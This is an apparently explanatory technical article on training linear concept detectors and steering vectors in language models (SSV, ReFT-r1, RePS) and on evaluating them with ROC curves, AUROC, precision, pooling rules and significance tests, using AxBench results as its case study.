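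Suppose the text contains the concept, and that g = (0.2, 0.4). The writing term is 1.5 × (0.2, 0.4) = (0.3, 0.6). Since g · w = 0.2 is positive, a larger push would make the text more likely, and the reading term is 0.2 × (1.5, 2) = (0.3, 0.4). With λ = 0.1, the penalty on the third token contributes (−0.05, 0.1). The total is (0.55, 1.1). A step of size 0.1 gives (1.055, 0.11), which becomes about (0.995, 0.104) after rescaling. The direction has turned slightly towards the second coordinate. The top-scoring tokens share this coordinate, and pushing along it also makes the text more likely.

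If the same activations came from a text without the concept, the gradient might instead be g = (−0.2, 0). The writing term would be (−0.3, 0), which lies along w, so rescaling removes its effect. The reading term would be −0.2 × (1.5, 2) = (−0.3, −0.4), which turns w away from the second coordinate. Ignoring the penalty, only the reading term changes the direction of w.

Because the length of w is fixed at 1, training can reduce the harm to such texts only by turning w so that they score lower or the push harms them less. If w could shrink, training could instead make every push smaller without changing the direction of w.

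### What negative examples contribute

The argument so far has assumed that steering toward the concept increases next-token loss on texts without the concept. This can be proved when the negative examples are the model's own unsteered outputs.

Let p₀ be the model's distribution over responses without a push and p_u its distribution under a push u. If the model samples its negative responses from p₀, their average loss under the push is

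H(p₀) + KL(p₀ ‖ p_u).

The entropy H(p₀) is the average loss without the push. The KL divergence measures how far p_u departs from p₀. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the push leaves the model's predictions unchanged. So no push can lower the average loss on text that the model itself would have produced.

For example, suppose the model gives each of two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5, and a push changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. Half of the sampled negatives become more likely, but the average loss still rises from 0.69 to 0.92.

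The cost of a small push has a useful form. At zero push, the average gradient over such texts is zero, because the loss is already at its minimum. For a push s w, the increase in loss is about

½ s² wᵀFw,

where F is the average of g gᵀ over the negative texts, with g taken at zero push. F is large in directions that strongly affect the model's predictions on ordinary text. As the formula is quadratic, doubling the push quadruples the cost.

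Adding negatives to SSV training would therefore have no effect on the first update on average. In later updates, they would steer w away from directions that disturb ordinary text. If the log-probability of the positive texts rose in proportion to the push, at a rate ḡ, and there were as many negatives as positives, the best w would be F⁻¹ḡ. This has the same form as the Fisher direction S⁻¹Δμ, but F measures how predictions respond to a push, while S measures how activations vary. Because the SSV applies the same push to every text, negatives train it to avoid side effects, not to give their activations lower scores.

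In ReFT-r1, the push depends on the score, so negative texts train detection directly. For a small push on these texts, g · w averages about −s wᵀFw, which is negative whenever the push has an effect. The reading term then moves w away from their top-scoring activations, and moves it further for texts with higher scores. Over a training set with both kinds of text, the reading term adds activations from positives where the push helps and subtracts activations from negatives where it hurts. This is a weighted version of the mean difference, with weights determined by the model's predictions.

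Training could also lower the loss by turning w towards directions that have little effect on the output, but this would not help detection. The positive texts counteract this, because a push that has no effect can't make them more likely.

The proof assumes that the negatives are sampled from the model at its usual temperature, with each token drawn according to its probability. If the model instead always picks its most likely token, a push that makes it more confident can lower the loss. If another model or a person wrote the negatives, a push towards that writer's style will probably lower the loss. In both cases, the negatives still discourage pushes that introduce the concept, but the loss can also reward changes unrelated to it.

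### Does ReFT-r1 train on negatives?

The published loss contains no labels, so it doesn't show whether the training set includes negative examples. AxBench supplies equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and according to Wu, Yu and colleagues, the two halves have different instructions.

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for concepts with many members, such as animals or countries, lists ReFT-r1 and the mean difference as methods that require both positive and negative examples. This description is second-hand, but it fits ReFT-r1's purpose as a detector.

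Without negative texts, the reading term would mostly move w towards the top-scoring activations of positive texts, which have much in common with activations on any text. Only the L1 penalty would provide a contrast, by lowering the scores of other tokens in the same positive texts. The detector might learn to pick out the tokens most related to the concept in a financial text without learning to give a gardening text a low score.

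Wu and colleagues present ReFT-r1 as combining the training objectives of linear probing and supervised steering. Taken literally, this is an overstatement, because the loss has no cross-entropy on labels and no other term that compares a score with a label. The claim holds in a looser sense if training includes negatives, because the gradient then has one part that trains the push and another that behaves like a probe's gradient. This combination depends on the push varying with the score, so a version of ReFT-r1 with a constant push would not have it, even with the same next-token loss.

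The SSV and ReFT-r1 both use next-token loss, but they can differ in whether their training includes negative examples and whether their scores affect the loss. A gap between them in detection performance would therefore not show whether next-token loss itself is good or bad for training detectors.

### Earlier methods that use the model's own computation

Researchers were optimising vectors through frozen language models before AxBench. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched for a vector that would make GPT-2 generate a particular sentence when added to its activations, and they usually recovered the sentence almost exactly. Each of their vectors encoded one sentence, whereas an SSV has to raise the probability of many texts that share a concept.

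In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), Li, Cotterell and Sachan used next-token prediction for probing. They wanted to address the worry that a classifier trained on a model's activations might learn a linguistic task by itself, which would make its success weak evidence about the model. They kept the model frozen, trained a continuous prompt in front of the text, and had the model predict the label as its next token. On five linguistic tasks, this method extracted information about as well as ordinary probes or better, while learning much less on its own. The predicted token answers a question about the text, whereas SSV training involves no such question and its detector is a direction instead of a prompt.

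ReFT-r1 is based directly on representation finetuning (ReFT), a method from 2024. The main version of ReFT, LoReFT, uses small trained matrices to change an activation by an amount that depends on the activation itself. One matrix determines what to read from the activation, and another determines both what to subtract from that reading and where to write the result. Wu, Yu and colleagues use LoReFT with four directions at each of four layers. ReFT-r1 reduces LoReFT to a single direction with a single score, which makes it usable as a concept detector.

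### Linear relational concepts

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, look for directions that represent facts such as "located in France", but they don't train these directions with next-token loss. They give the model prompts like "Paris is located in the country of" and use derivatives to study how the activation at the subject, Paris, affects the activation at the object, France.

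Following earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, they approximate this relation by

o ≈ W s + b,

where s is the subject's activation at one layer and o is the object's activation at a later layer. (Here s is a vector, not ReFT-r1's score.) The matrix W is an average Jacobian over about 20 prompts. A Jacobian lists how fast each number in the object's activation changes as each number in the subject's activation changes. For every object, they then run the approximation backwards:

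v = average of W⁺(o − b),

where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. After rescaling to length 1, v is the linear relational concept (LRC) for that object. Its dot product with the activation of a new city serves as a score for whether the city is in France.

The SSV and the LRC both use derivatives of the model, but in nearly opposite ways. Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.5, and the goal is to change the object's activation by (1, 1). The inverse of W gives (0.1, 2), which W maps to (1, 1). A gradient passes through the transpose of W instead, which gives (10, 0.5). The gradient is larger for coordinates with a strong effect, while the inverse is smaller for them because a small change is enough. A full inverse would give enormous values to coordinates with almost no effect, so Chanin and colleagues keep only the 192 strongest directions of W, out of more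 than 4,000 dimensions in Llama2-7b.

They tested the method on a dataset with 47 kinds of relation and over 10,000 examples, after removing relations they couldn't test and prompts that the model answered wrongly. For each subject, they predicted the object whose direction had the highest dot product with the subject's activation. In Llama2-7b, accuracy averaged 0.81 for LRCs, 0.73 for a linear support vector machine (a maximum-margin classifier) and 0.70 for the average activation of each object's examples. In GPT-J, the corresponding averages were 0.81, 0.75 and 0.73.

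This is early evidence that a direction taken from the model's computation can classify better than one fitted to labels. But the result depended heavily on the choice of layer. When they used the first token of the object at the final layer, as the earlier work had done, accuracy in Llama2-7b fell to 0.74, only just above the support vector machine. The support vector machine may also have been at a disadvantage, because it had no intercept and they rescaled its directions to length 1 before comparing scores. Their test was to pick which of several objects fits a subject, so it is weaker evidence about whether one score can separate texts with a concept from ordinary texts.

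### Later objectives based on preferences

Next-token loss on positive texts raises the probability of a response that contains the concept, without comparing it with the response the model would otherwise give. Preference objectives compare the two, using a prompt x with an original response y and a steered response yᶜ that contains the concept.

Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) for training steering vectors. BiPO trains w so that steering along it raises the probability of yᶜ relative to y, and steering in the opposite direction lowers it. Both probabilities are measured relative to those of the unsteered model. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that this keeps the steered model too close to the original, since concepts like "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" often require very unlikely responses.

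Their alternative, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), drops the comparison with the unsteered model's probabilities from the main terms. For a positive push, it computes

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x, push) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x, push),

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. The loss is −log σ(Δ⁺). This has the same form as the pairwise logistic margin, but it compares the probabilities of two texts, where the pairwise margin compares two probe scores. The weight β⁺ is the amount by which the unsteered model's log-probability for y exceeds that for yᶜ, or 1 if that amount is smaller.

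A large weight β⁺ can make this half of RePS behave much like ordinary next-token loss on the steered response. Suppose the original response y and the steered response yᶜ each have 80 tokens, and the unsteered model gives them log-probabilities of −40 and −120. Then β⁺ is 80, and before any steering Δ⁺ = 80 × (−1.5) + 0.5 = −119.5. At such values −log σ(Δ⁺) is almost exactly −Δ⁺, so the steered response counts 80 times as much per token as the original one.

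The other half is more interesting for detection. Instead of adding a push, the steering-vector version of RePS removes part of each activation:

hᵢ → hᵢ − ReLU(hᵢ · w) w / ‖w‖².

The removal step sets an activation's score along w to zero if the score is positive, and leaves the activation unchanged if it is negative. Training adjusts w to make the original response more likely than the steered one after this step.

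Removing a component can only make the concept-bearing response less likely if the activations had that component to begin with. To a first approximation, the removal changes the log-probability of yᶜ by

−Σᵢ ReLU(hᵢ · w)(gᵢ · w) / ‖w‖².

This is strongly negative only if tokens in the concept-bearing text score high along w where the direction also helps the model predict that text. Training an SSV does not require this. RePS therefore pushes w to align with the concept's representation in ordinary activations, somewhat like the reading term in ReFT-r1.

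Wu, Yu and colleagues found that RePS trained better steering vectors than next-token loss in all six settings they tried, but they leave open why. Their main experiments measure steering and suppression, including suppression when users try to override the instructions, but not detection. The AxBench leaderboard that lists RePS also ranks only steering methods. The case for training detectors with RePS therefore rests on its formula. AxBench already includes code for scoring detection, so testing this would probably take little work.

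## How do ROC curves and AUROC compare detectors?

Detectors rarely score texts on a common scale. A score of 3 may be high for one detector and ordinary for another, so researchers usually compare detectors by how well each one ranks texts with the concept above texts without it. A ROC curve shows how well a detector does this, and AUROC summarizes the curve as one number.

### A ROC curve built by hand

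Suppose a detector gives three positive texts the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three negative texts the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. To use it, someone has to pick a threshold and flag every text that scores above it. The true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of positives above the threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives above it. Start with a threshold above every score, then lower it past one text at a time:

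| Threshold falls below | Newly flagged text | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | positive | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | positive | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.7 | negative | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | positive | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | negative | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | negative | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve joins these points, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. Each positive moves the curve up by 1/3, and each negative moves it right by 1/3. The area under the curve consists of three columns, each 1/3 wide, with heights 2/3, 1 and 1, so the total is 2/9 + 3/9 + 3/9 = 8/9, or about 0.89.

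Counting pairs gives the same answer. Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs, and the positive scores higher in eight of them. The exception is the positive at 0.4 paired with the negative at 0.7. The two calculations agree because each negative adds one column to the area under the curve, and the column's height is the share of positives that score higher than that negative. Adding up the areas of the columns therefore counts the correctly ordered pairs and divides by nine. The same argument works for any number of texts.

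If a positive and a negative have equal scores, the threshold passes both at once and the curve takes a diagonal step, which gives the pair half credit. Ties at zero are common when a detector applies ReLU. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that some plotting tools instead draw the lower edge of the step, which gives tied pairs no credit. If half the positives and all the negatives score zero, AUROC is 0.75 with the diagonal step and 0.5 with the lower edge.

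### What AUROC ignores

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying all six scores by 100, cubing them or converting them to log-odds leaves the area at 8/9.

AUROC therefore does not measure calibration. When a calibrated probe assigns many texts a probability of 0.9, roughly 90% of those texts contain the concept. A badly overconfident probe can have the same AUROC as a calibrated one.

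AUROC also does not measure whether a threshold will work on new data. Suppose each of the six texts in the example has a counterpart from another source that scores 0.5 higher. The order is unchanged, so AUROC within the new source is still 8/9. But a threshold of 0.5, which misclassified one text in each class in the original example, now flags every text from the new source.

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which is the share of texts that contain the concept. TPR uses only positives and FPR uses only negatives, so copying every negative 100 times would leave the curve unchanged. This makes results comparable between test sets with different proportions of positives, but it hides a serious problem with rare concepts, where most of the texts a detector flags can be false positives even if its FPR is low.

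### Curves that cross

A detector whose ROC curve lies above another's everywhere is better at every FPR. When the curves cross, the better choice depends on how many false positives the user can tolerate, even if the areas under them are equal.

Suppose detector A scores half of the positives above every negative and scores the other half like negatives. It might respond to texts that name financial risk outright and miss those that only imply it. Detector B scores half of the negatives below every positive and scores the other half like positives. It might respond to anything about money, giving low scores to gardening texts but not to bank advertisements.

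A's curve rises vertically from the origin to a TPR of 0.5, then runs straight to the top right corner. B's curve runs straight from the origin to a TPR of 1 at an FPR of 0.5, then stays flat. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.75. But at an FPR of 5%, A finds 52.5% of the positives and B finds 10%. The curves cross at an FPR of one third. At an FPR of 50%, B finds every positive and A finds 75%.

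The left edge of the plot matters most to someone who can check only the highest-scoring texts. Saito and Rehmsmeier review a version of the ROC plot that stretches this edge. With one common setting, FPRs from 0 to 0.5 take up 97% of the horizontal axis. It is simpler to report the TPR at a fixed low FPR alongside AUROC.

### Rare concepts, precision and F1

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and 1% of texts contain the concept. Among 10,000 texts, it flags 90 of the 100 positives and 495 of the 9,900 negatives. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that contain the concept, is 90/585, or about 15%. If half of the texts contained the concept, the same detector would have a precision of about 95%.

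In general, with base rate π,

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

At a low base rate, precision depends mostly on the ratio of TPR to FPR. Detector B's ratio is 2 along the whole rising part of its curve, so its precision never exceeds about 2% at a base rate of 1%. Detector A has 100% precision and finds half of the positives when the threshold is just above the highest-scoring negative.

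F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

For the detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, F1 is 0.92 when half of the texts are positive and 0.26 when 1% are. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the test set's base rate.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still have low precision. If scores are Gaussian with the same spread in both classes, a detector with a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 5% has an AUROC of about 0.98. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 finds half of the positives at an FPR of 1%. At a base rate of 1%, about a third of the texts it flags are positives. Finding 90% of the positives raises the FPR to about 15% and lowers precision to about 6%.

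Small test sets can't show whether a detector is good enough for a rare concept. With 36 negatives, the lowest measurable FPR above zero is 2.8%. Even if none of the 36 scores above the threshold, the true FPR could plausibly be as high as 8%. With a TPR of 90% and a base rate of 1%, precision could then be anywhere from 10% to 100%. This is why Wu and colleagues also calculate F1 with 3,600 extra negatives per concept, which lowers the share of positives to about 1%.

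### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that it is more informative than a ROC curve when negatives greatly outnumber positives. In their example, a classifier has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 on two datasets of 20 items, so both results fall at the same point on a ROC plot. Accuracy is also 0.6 on both. But precision is 0.6 on the dataset with 10 positives and 10 negatives, and only 0.33 on the one with 5 positives and 15 negatives.

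They object that people who see a low FPR wrongly conclude that most flagged items are correct. They don't claim that the ROC plot itself is mathematically wrong. A precision-recall plot directly shows the share of flagged items that are correct. Its baseline also depends on the data, because a random classifier's precision equals the share of positives, which is about 0.09 when there is one positive for every ten negatives.

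McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject a stronger claim that many researchers make: that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a better way to compare models whenever positives are rare. They show that the two areas differ in how they weight mistakes. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive, and let q(t) be the share of all texts that score above t. Then

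AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)],

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / q(t)],

where E is the average over positives. AUROC counts every false positive equally. AUPRC divides by q(t), which is small near the top of the ranking, so it penalises high-scoring false positives most.

For example, suppose a detector ranks six texts from highest to lowest score as N P P N P N, where P is a positive and N a negative. AUROC is 5/9, and swapping either the first two texts or the fourth and fifth raises it to 6/9. Average precision, a standard estimate of AUPRC, rises from 0.59 to 0.76 with the top swap but only to 0.64 with the lower one. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC gives more weight to swaps near the top whatever the proportion of positives, so class imbalance alone is no reason to prefer it.

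McDermott and colleagues also argue that AUPRC can be unfair to groups in which positives are rare. In a simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. Adjusting the scores to raise AUPRC mostly improved the ranking within the first group, while adjusting them to raise AUROC improved both about equally. The effect was weaker on four real datasets, and results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives. For concept detection, the groups could be genres. If financial risk is common in news and rare in fiction, selecting a probe by AUPRC could favour one that works well on news.

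Their search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that made the claim about class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. This suggests the preference for AUPRC spread partly by habit, but it isn't evidence for or against the claim itself.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly defend the precision-recall curve as a way to judge a finished classifier, while McDermott and colleagues mainly criticise using the area under it (AUPRC) to choose between models. McDermott's group also recommends AUPRC for some tasks, such as searches where false positives are a serious problem and fairness between groups isn't a concern. Filtering a large collection for a rare concept can be such a task. The papers do disagree about comparing classifiers in general, for which Saito and Rehmsmeier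 consider AUPRC effective.

AUROC seems a better default than AUPRC for comparing training objectives, because no single use determines which mistakes matter most. AUPRC calculated on a half-positive test set also wouldn't show how precise a probe is when the concept is rare, because precision depends on the proportion of positives in the test set. For a specific use, it is better to estimate precision at the base rate expected there.

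### Turning token scores into a text score

Pooling is the rule that turns a probe's token scores into one score for the whole text. Changing this rule can reverse a ranking even when the probe's direction stays the same.

Suppose a positive text has token scores (0, 0, 0, 3) and a negative text has (1, 1, 1, 1). The maximum ranks the positive text higher, at 3 against 1, but the mean ranks it lower, at 0.75 against 1. If the labels were swapped, only the mean would rank the texts correctly. The maximum suits a concept that appears clearly in one place, while the mean suits weak evidence spread over the whole text.

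A linear probe scores each token as w · h, so averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. Mean pooling is therefore still a linear probe on one vector per text, but maximum pooling is not, because the highest score can come from different tokens in different texts.

The maximum also tends to grow with the length of the text. If 0.1% of tokens in negative texts exceed the threshold, and they do so independently, the detector wrongly flags about 10% of 100-token texts and 63% of 1,000-token texts. This can inflate AUROC when positive texts are longer than negative ones. Suppose token scores are random, but positive texts have 200 tokens and negative texts have 100. The highest of the 300 scores is equally likely to fall on any token, so it falls in the positive text two thirds of the time. AUROC is 0.67 even though the scores contain no information about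 the concept.

The best evidence for using the maximum token score comes from *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which studied images as well as text. Many tokens labelled as part of a concept scored no higher than tokens from texts or images without it. In one image dataset, even at the best layers, only about 40% of the concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token above that level.

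They then used linear directions in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct to detect concepts with different pooling rules, choosing the layer and threshold for each on validation data. F1 scores on the three text datasets were:

| Dataset | Maximum | Mean | Last token | Summary token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| El Capitan | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| GoEmotions | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

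Taking the maximum could work well even if most of a concept's tokens stood out. To check whether they did, Goldberg and colleagues varied the share of those tokens that scored above the threshold. For most concepts, F1 was highest when only the top 5–10% scored above it. Lower thresholds included more of the concept's tokens, but also too many others. Directions from sparse autoencoders, however, gave similar results across a range of thresholds, perhaps because their training already favours a few strong activations.

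Goldberg and colleagues explain the pattern with attention heads that both read and write along the concept's direction. In a simplified version, one head changes token i's score sᵢ to

sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ,

where the attention weights αᵢⱼ are proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ), and λ and γ are positive constants. A high-scoring token attends more to other high-scoring tokens and gets a larger boost. Suppose eight of ten tokens score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2. With λ = γ = 0.5, the scores become about 0.15, 1.29 and 2.48. The gap between the top two tokens grows from 1 to 1.20, while the gap between the second token and the rest grows from 1 to 1.14.

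Removing such heads narrowed the gap between the highest scores and the rest more than removing random heads did, which supports this explanation. But the theory doesn't explain why a few tokens score higher in the first place. The formula also lets every token attend to the whole text, whereas tokens in most language models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens.

The maximum isn't always the right choice, and other pooling rules don't have a fixed order either. In tests by EleutherAI, a research group, probes on the mean activation generally beat probes on the last token in one family of text classification datasets, and did worse in another. The group also tried attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. With one head and no adjustment for position, such a probe computes

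Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ), with aₜ proportional to exp(q · hₜ),

where training chooses both q and v. If q is zero, this is mean pooling. If q is a large positive multiple of v, almost all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token, which approximates the maximum. With eight heads, attention probes mostly beat mean probes, but one head gave mixed results. Learning the pooling rule therefore adds flexibility without guaranteeing a better detector.

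An AUROC for whole texts thus measures a direction together with a pooling rule. A comparison of training objectives needs the same rule for every method, though that rule may still suit some directions better than others. Readers also need to know which rule produced the scores, but the AxBench paper is inconsistent, describing both the maximum and the mean.

### How uncertain is the AUROC for one concept?

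With 36 positives and 36 negatives, AUROC is computed over 1,296 pairs, but these pairs aren't independent. Each text appears in 36 of them, so one unusual text can affect many pairs. The standard error of an AUROC of 0.95 is therefore larger than the 0.006 it would be if the pairs were independent.

A formula published by Hanley and McNeil in 1982 allows for this. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, the variance is

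[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ approximates the chance that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and Q₂ the chance that one positive outscores two random negatives. Medical researchers use the formula to plan studies. For example, *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices* expected an AUROC of 0.75 from 41 cases in one group and 152 in the other, which gave a standard error of about 0.047.

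For A = 0.95 and 36 texts in each class, Q₁ is 0.9048, Q₂ is 0.9256 and A² is 0.9025. The variance is

(0.0475 + 35 × 0.0023 + 35 × 0.0231) / 1,296 ≈ 0.00072,

so the standard error is about 0.027, more than four times the figure for independent pairs. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 0.90 to just over 1. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, a symmetric interval is only a rough guide this close to the limit.

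Rankings based on a few positives can be almost meaningless. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) compared four detectors of false answers on two small language models. Each model answered 200 questions, and the correct answers formed the positive class, but one model got only 5 right and the other 12. The 95% intervals for AUROC were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. On one model, the best detector scored 0.84 and the worst 0.69, yet their intervals overlapped.

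Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts" on the second model, with a rank correlation of −0.8. That conclusion is too strong, because four detectors can be ranked in only 24 ways, and a random ranking would give a correlation of −0.8 or lower one time in six.

### Averaging over many concepts

Wu and colleagues average AUROC over 500 concepts in each setting. The standard error of an average is

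standard error = standard deviation / √N,

where N is the number of concepts. If every concept had a true AUROC of 0.95 and an independent error of 0.027, the error of the average would be 0.027/√500, or about 0.0012. In reality some concepts are also harder than others. If true AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.05, the measured values would have one of √(0.05² + 0.027²) ≈ 0.057, and the standard error of the average would be about 0.0025.

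Neither figure makes the result for a particular concept more precise. That concept's AUROC still comes from 72 texts and has an error of about 0.027. A benchmark with 500 concepts can show that one method is better on average by half a percentage point without showing which is better for financial risk.

The formula contains a square root because independent errors tend to cancel, as Nicholls (2014) shows in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*. But Wu and colleagues reuse the same ordinary negative texts across concepts, so errors on different concepts may not be independent. If the correlation between any two concepts' errors were only 0.05, the part of the standard error due to test sampling would be about 0.006 instead of 0.0012, and adding more concepts would hardly reduce it.

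A mean AUROC also hides how much results vary across concepts. The mean is 0.94 if every concept scores 0.94, but also if 90% of concepts score 0.99 and the rest score 0.49, which is no better than chance.

The same applies to mean ROC curves, which usually show the average TPR across concepts at each FPR. The area under the mean curve equals the mean AUROC, but its shape may not match any concept's curve. For example, averaging the curves of a perfect detector for one concept and a random detector for another gives the curve of detector A, which found half of the positives with no false positives. Readers can't tell from the mean curve alone whether a method partly detects every concept or completely fails on half of them.

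Putting all the concepts' texts into a single ROC curve can lower AUROC even when each concept's positives all score above its negatives. Suppose one concept has a positive text that scores 10 and a negative that scores 8, and another has a positive that scores 2 and a negative that scores 1. Each concept has an AUROC of 1. When the texts are combined, the positive at 2 scores below the negative at 8, and AUROC falls to 3/4. The combined curve also measures whether one threshold works for all concepts, which an average of the separate AUROCs does not.

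### Paired comparisons

If two methods are tested on the same concepts, an easy concept tends to raise both scores and a hard one tends to lower both. A paired test removes this shared variation by first subtracting one AUROC from the other for each concept. It then divides the average difference by its standard error,

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of differences / √N).

With hundreds of concepts, a t value beyond about ±2 is significant at the usual 5% level. Wu and colleagues use this test to compare methods.

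A paired test can detect smaller gaps between two methods when their AUROCs are positively correlated across concepts. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference between two AUROCs as V₁ + V₂ − 2C, where V₁ and V₂ are the separate variances and C is the covariance between the two AUROCs. Suppose each method's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.06 across concepts, with a correlation of 0.8 between methods. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.038. With 500 concepts, a mean gap of 0.005 gives t ≈ 2.9 in a paired test but only about 1.3 in an unpaired test.

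A statistically significant gap between two methods may be too small to matter in practice, and the lack of a significant gap doesn't prove that they are equally good. A method that is weaker on average can also be much better on some concepts.

Researchers often use DeLong's test to compare two detectors on one concept. The test divides the difference in AUROC by its standard error, which, as *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains, it estimates from pairs of one positive and one negative example. Testing both detectors on the same examples helps reduce the standard error, but with a small test set it can still be too large to tell the detectors apart. Suppose two detectors have AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.92 on the same 36 positives and 36 negatives, and the errors of the two estimates have a correlation of 0.6. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the difference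 of 0.03 is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.028.

DeLong's test treats the trained detectors as fixed. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* notes that the test accounts for the variation from drawing a different test sample. It doesn't show whether the same objective would perform better again with new training texts. A paired test across concepts captures some of the variation from training texts, because each concept has its own positive training texts. But all the concepts in a setting share one language model and one layer, so even a very small standard error is little evidence that the result would hold for other models or layers.

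## Do detectors trained on next-token loss detect concepts better?

Detectors trained on next-token loss sometimes detect concepts better, but not on average. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 detected concepts better than the linear probe and the mean difference at three of four layers, and much worse at the fourth. The supervised steering vector (SSV), which also uses next-token loss, did worse on average than the other three methods. These results are weak evidence about next-token loss itself because the methods differ in several other ways.

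### How AxBench tests detection

Wu and colleagues tested detectors at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and at layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. For each of these four layers, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with short descriptions of SAE latents, mostly written by language models. The concepts include "references to debugging processes and tools" and "biographical information about a person" (Rumbelow, 2026, *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*).

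Each concept has 144 training texts and about 72 test texts, half of them positive. Each text consists of an instruction and a response. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to include the concept, wrote the positive responses. The Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negative responses, with no prompt about any concept. Only the test set contains hard negatives, and its exact size depends on how many of them were valid.

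A detector can do fairly well on this test without recognising the concept. It could learn to tell GPT-4o-mini's writing from Gemma's, although the hard negatives limit this shortcut because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too. It could also rely on genre, because Wu and colleagues assign each concept to text, code or maths, and the positive responses answer instructions from that genre. The ordinary negatives are 70% text, 15% code and 15% maths for every concept. For a code concept, a detector that recognised only code would rank the positives above 85% of the ordinary negatives and tie them with the rest, giving an AUROC of 0.925 on those texts. For a text concept, a detector that recognised only text would get 0.65. Every method can use these shortcuts, which probably narrows the gaps between them.

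### AUROC at each layer

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| SSV | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.912 |
| Mean difference | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |

ReFT-r1 leads the linear probe by 0.012, 0.019 and 0.033 at the first three sites and trails it by 0.073 at layer 31. Over the first three sites alone, the averages would be 0.961 for ReFT-r1, 0.950 for the mean difference, 0.940 for the probe and 0.931 for the SSV. Layer 31 therefore has a large effect on the overall ranking, though there is no good reason to leave it out.

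Wu and colleagues report no significant difference between ReFT-r1, the mean difference and the probe in a paired t-test. At individual sites, though, the gaps between ReFT-r1 and the probe are far larger than the standard error, which is roughly 0.0017 for a paired comparison over 500 concepts. These gaps cancel because some favor ReFT-r1 and others favor the probe.

For predicting results at a new layer or in a new model, the relevant sample is the four sites rather than the 2,000 concepts. The average gap between ReFT-r1 and the probe across sites is −0.002, with a standard error of 0.024. Because there are only four sites, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.08 to +0.07. So the data are compatible with a large average advantage for either method.

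The SSV detects concepts surprisingly well for a vector that wasn't trained as a detector. It was trained only on positive texts, yet it scored above 0.9 at three sites and slightly beat both the probe and the mean difference at layer 20 of the 2B model. This supports the idea that concept-bearing text scores high along the same directions that later layers use to predict it. Some of the SSV's success may come from GPT-4o-mini's style, which it also learns to imitate.

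Detectors that use gradients can still perform badly. Wu and colleagues also tested two attribution methods, which train a classifier on activations and then use its gradients to measure how much each token matters. Both did worse than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.426 and 0.246. A likely reason is that these methods add up the absolute values of the gradients, so a token that counts strongly against the concept can score as high as one that counts strongly for it.

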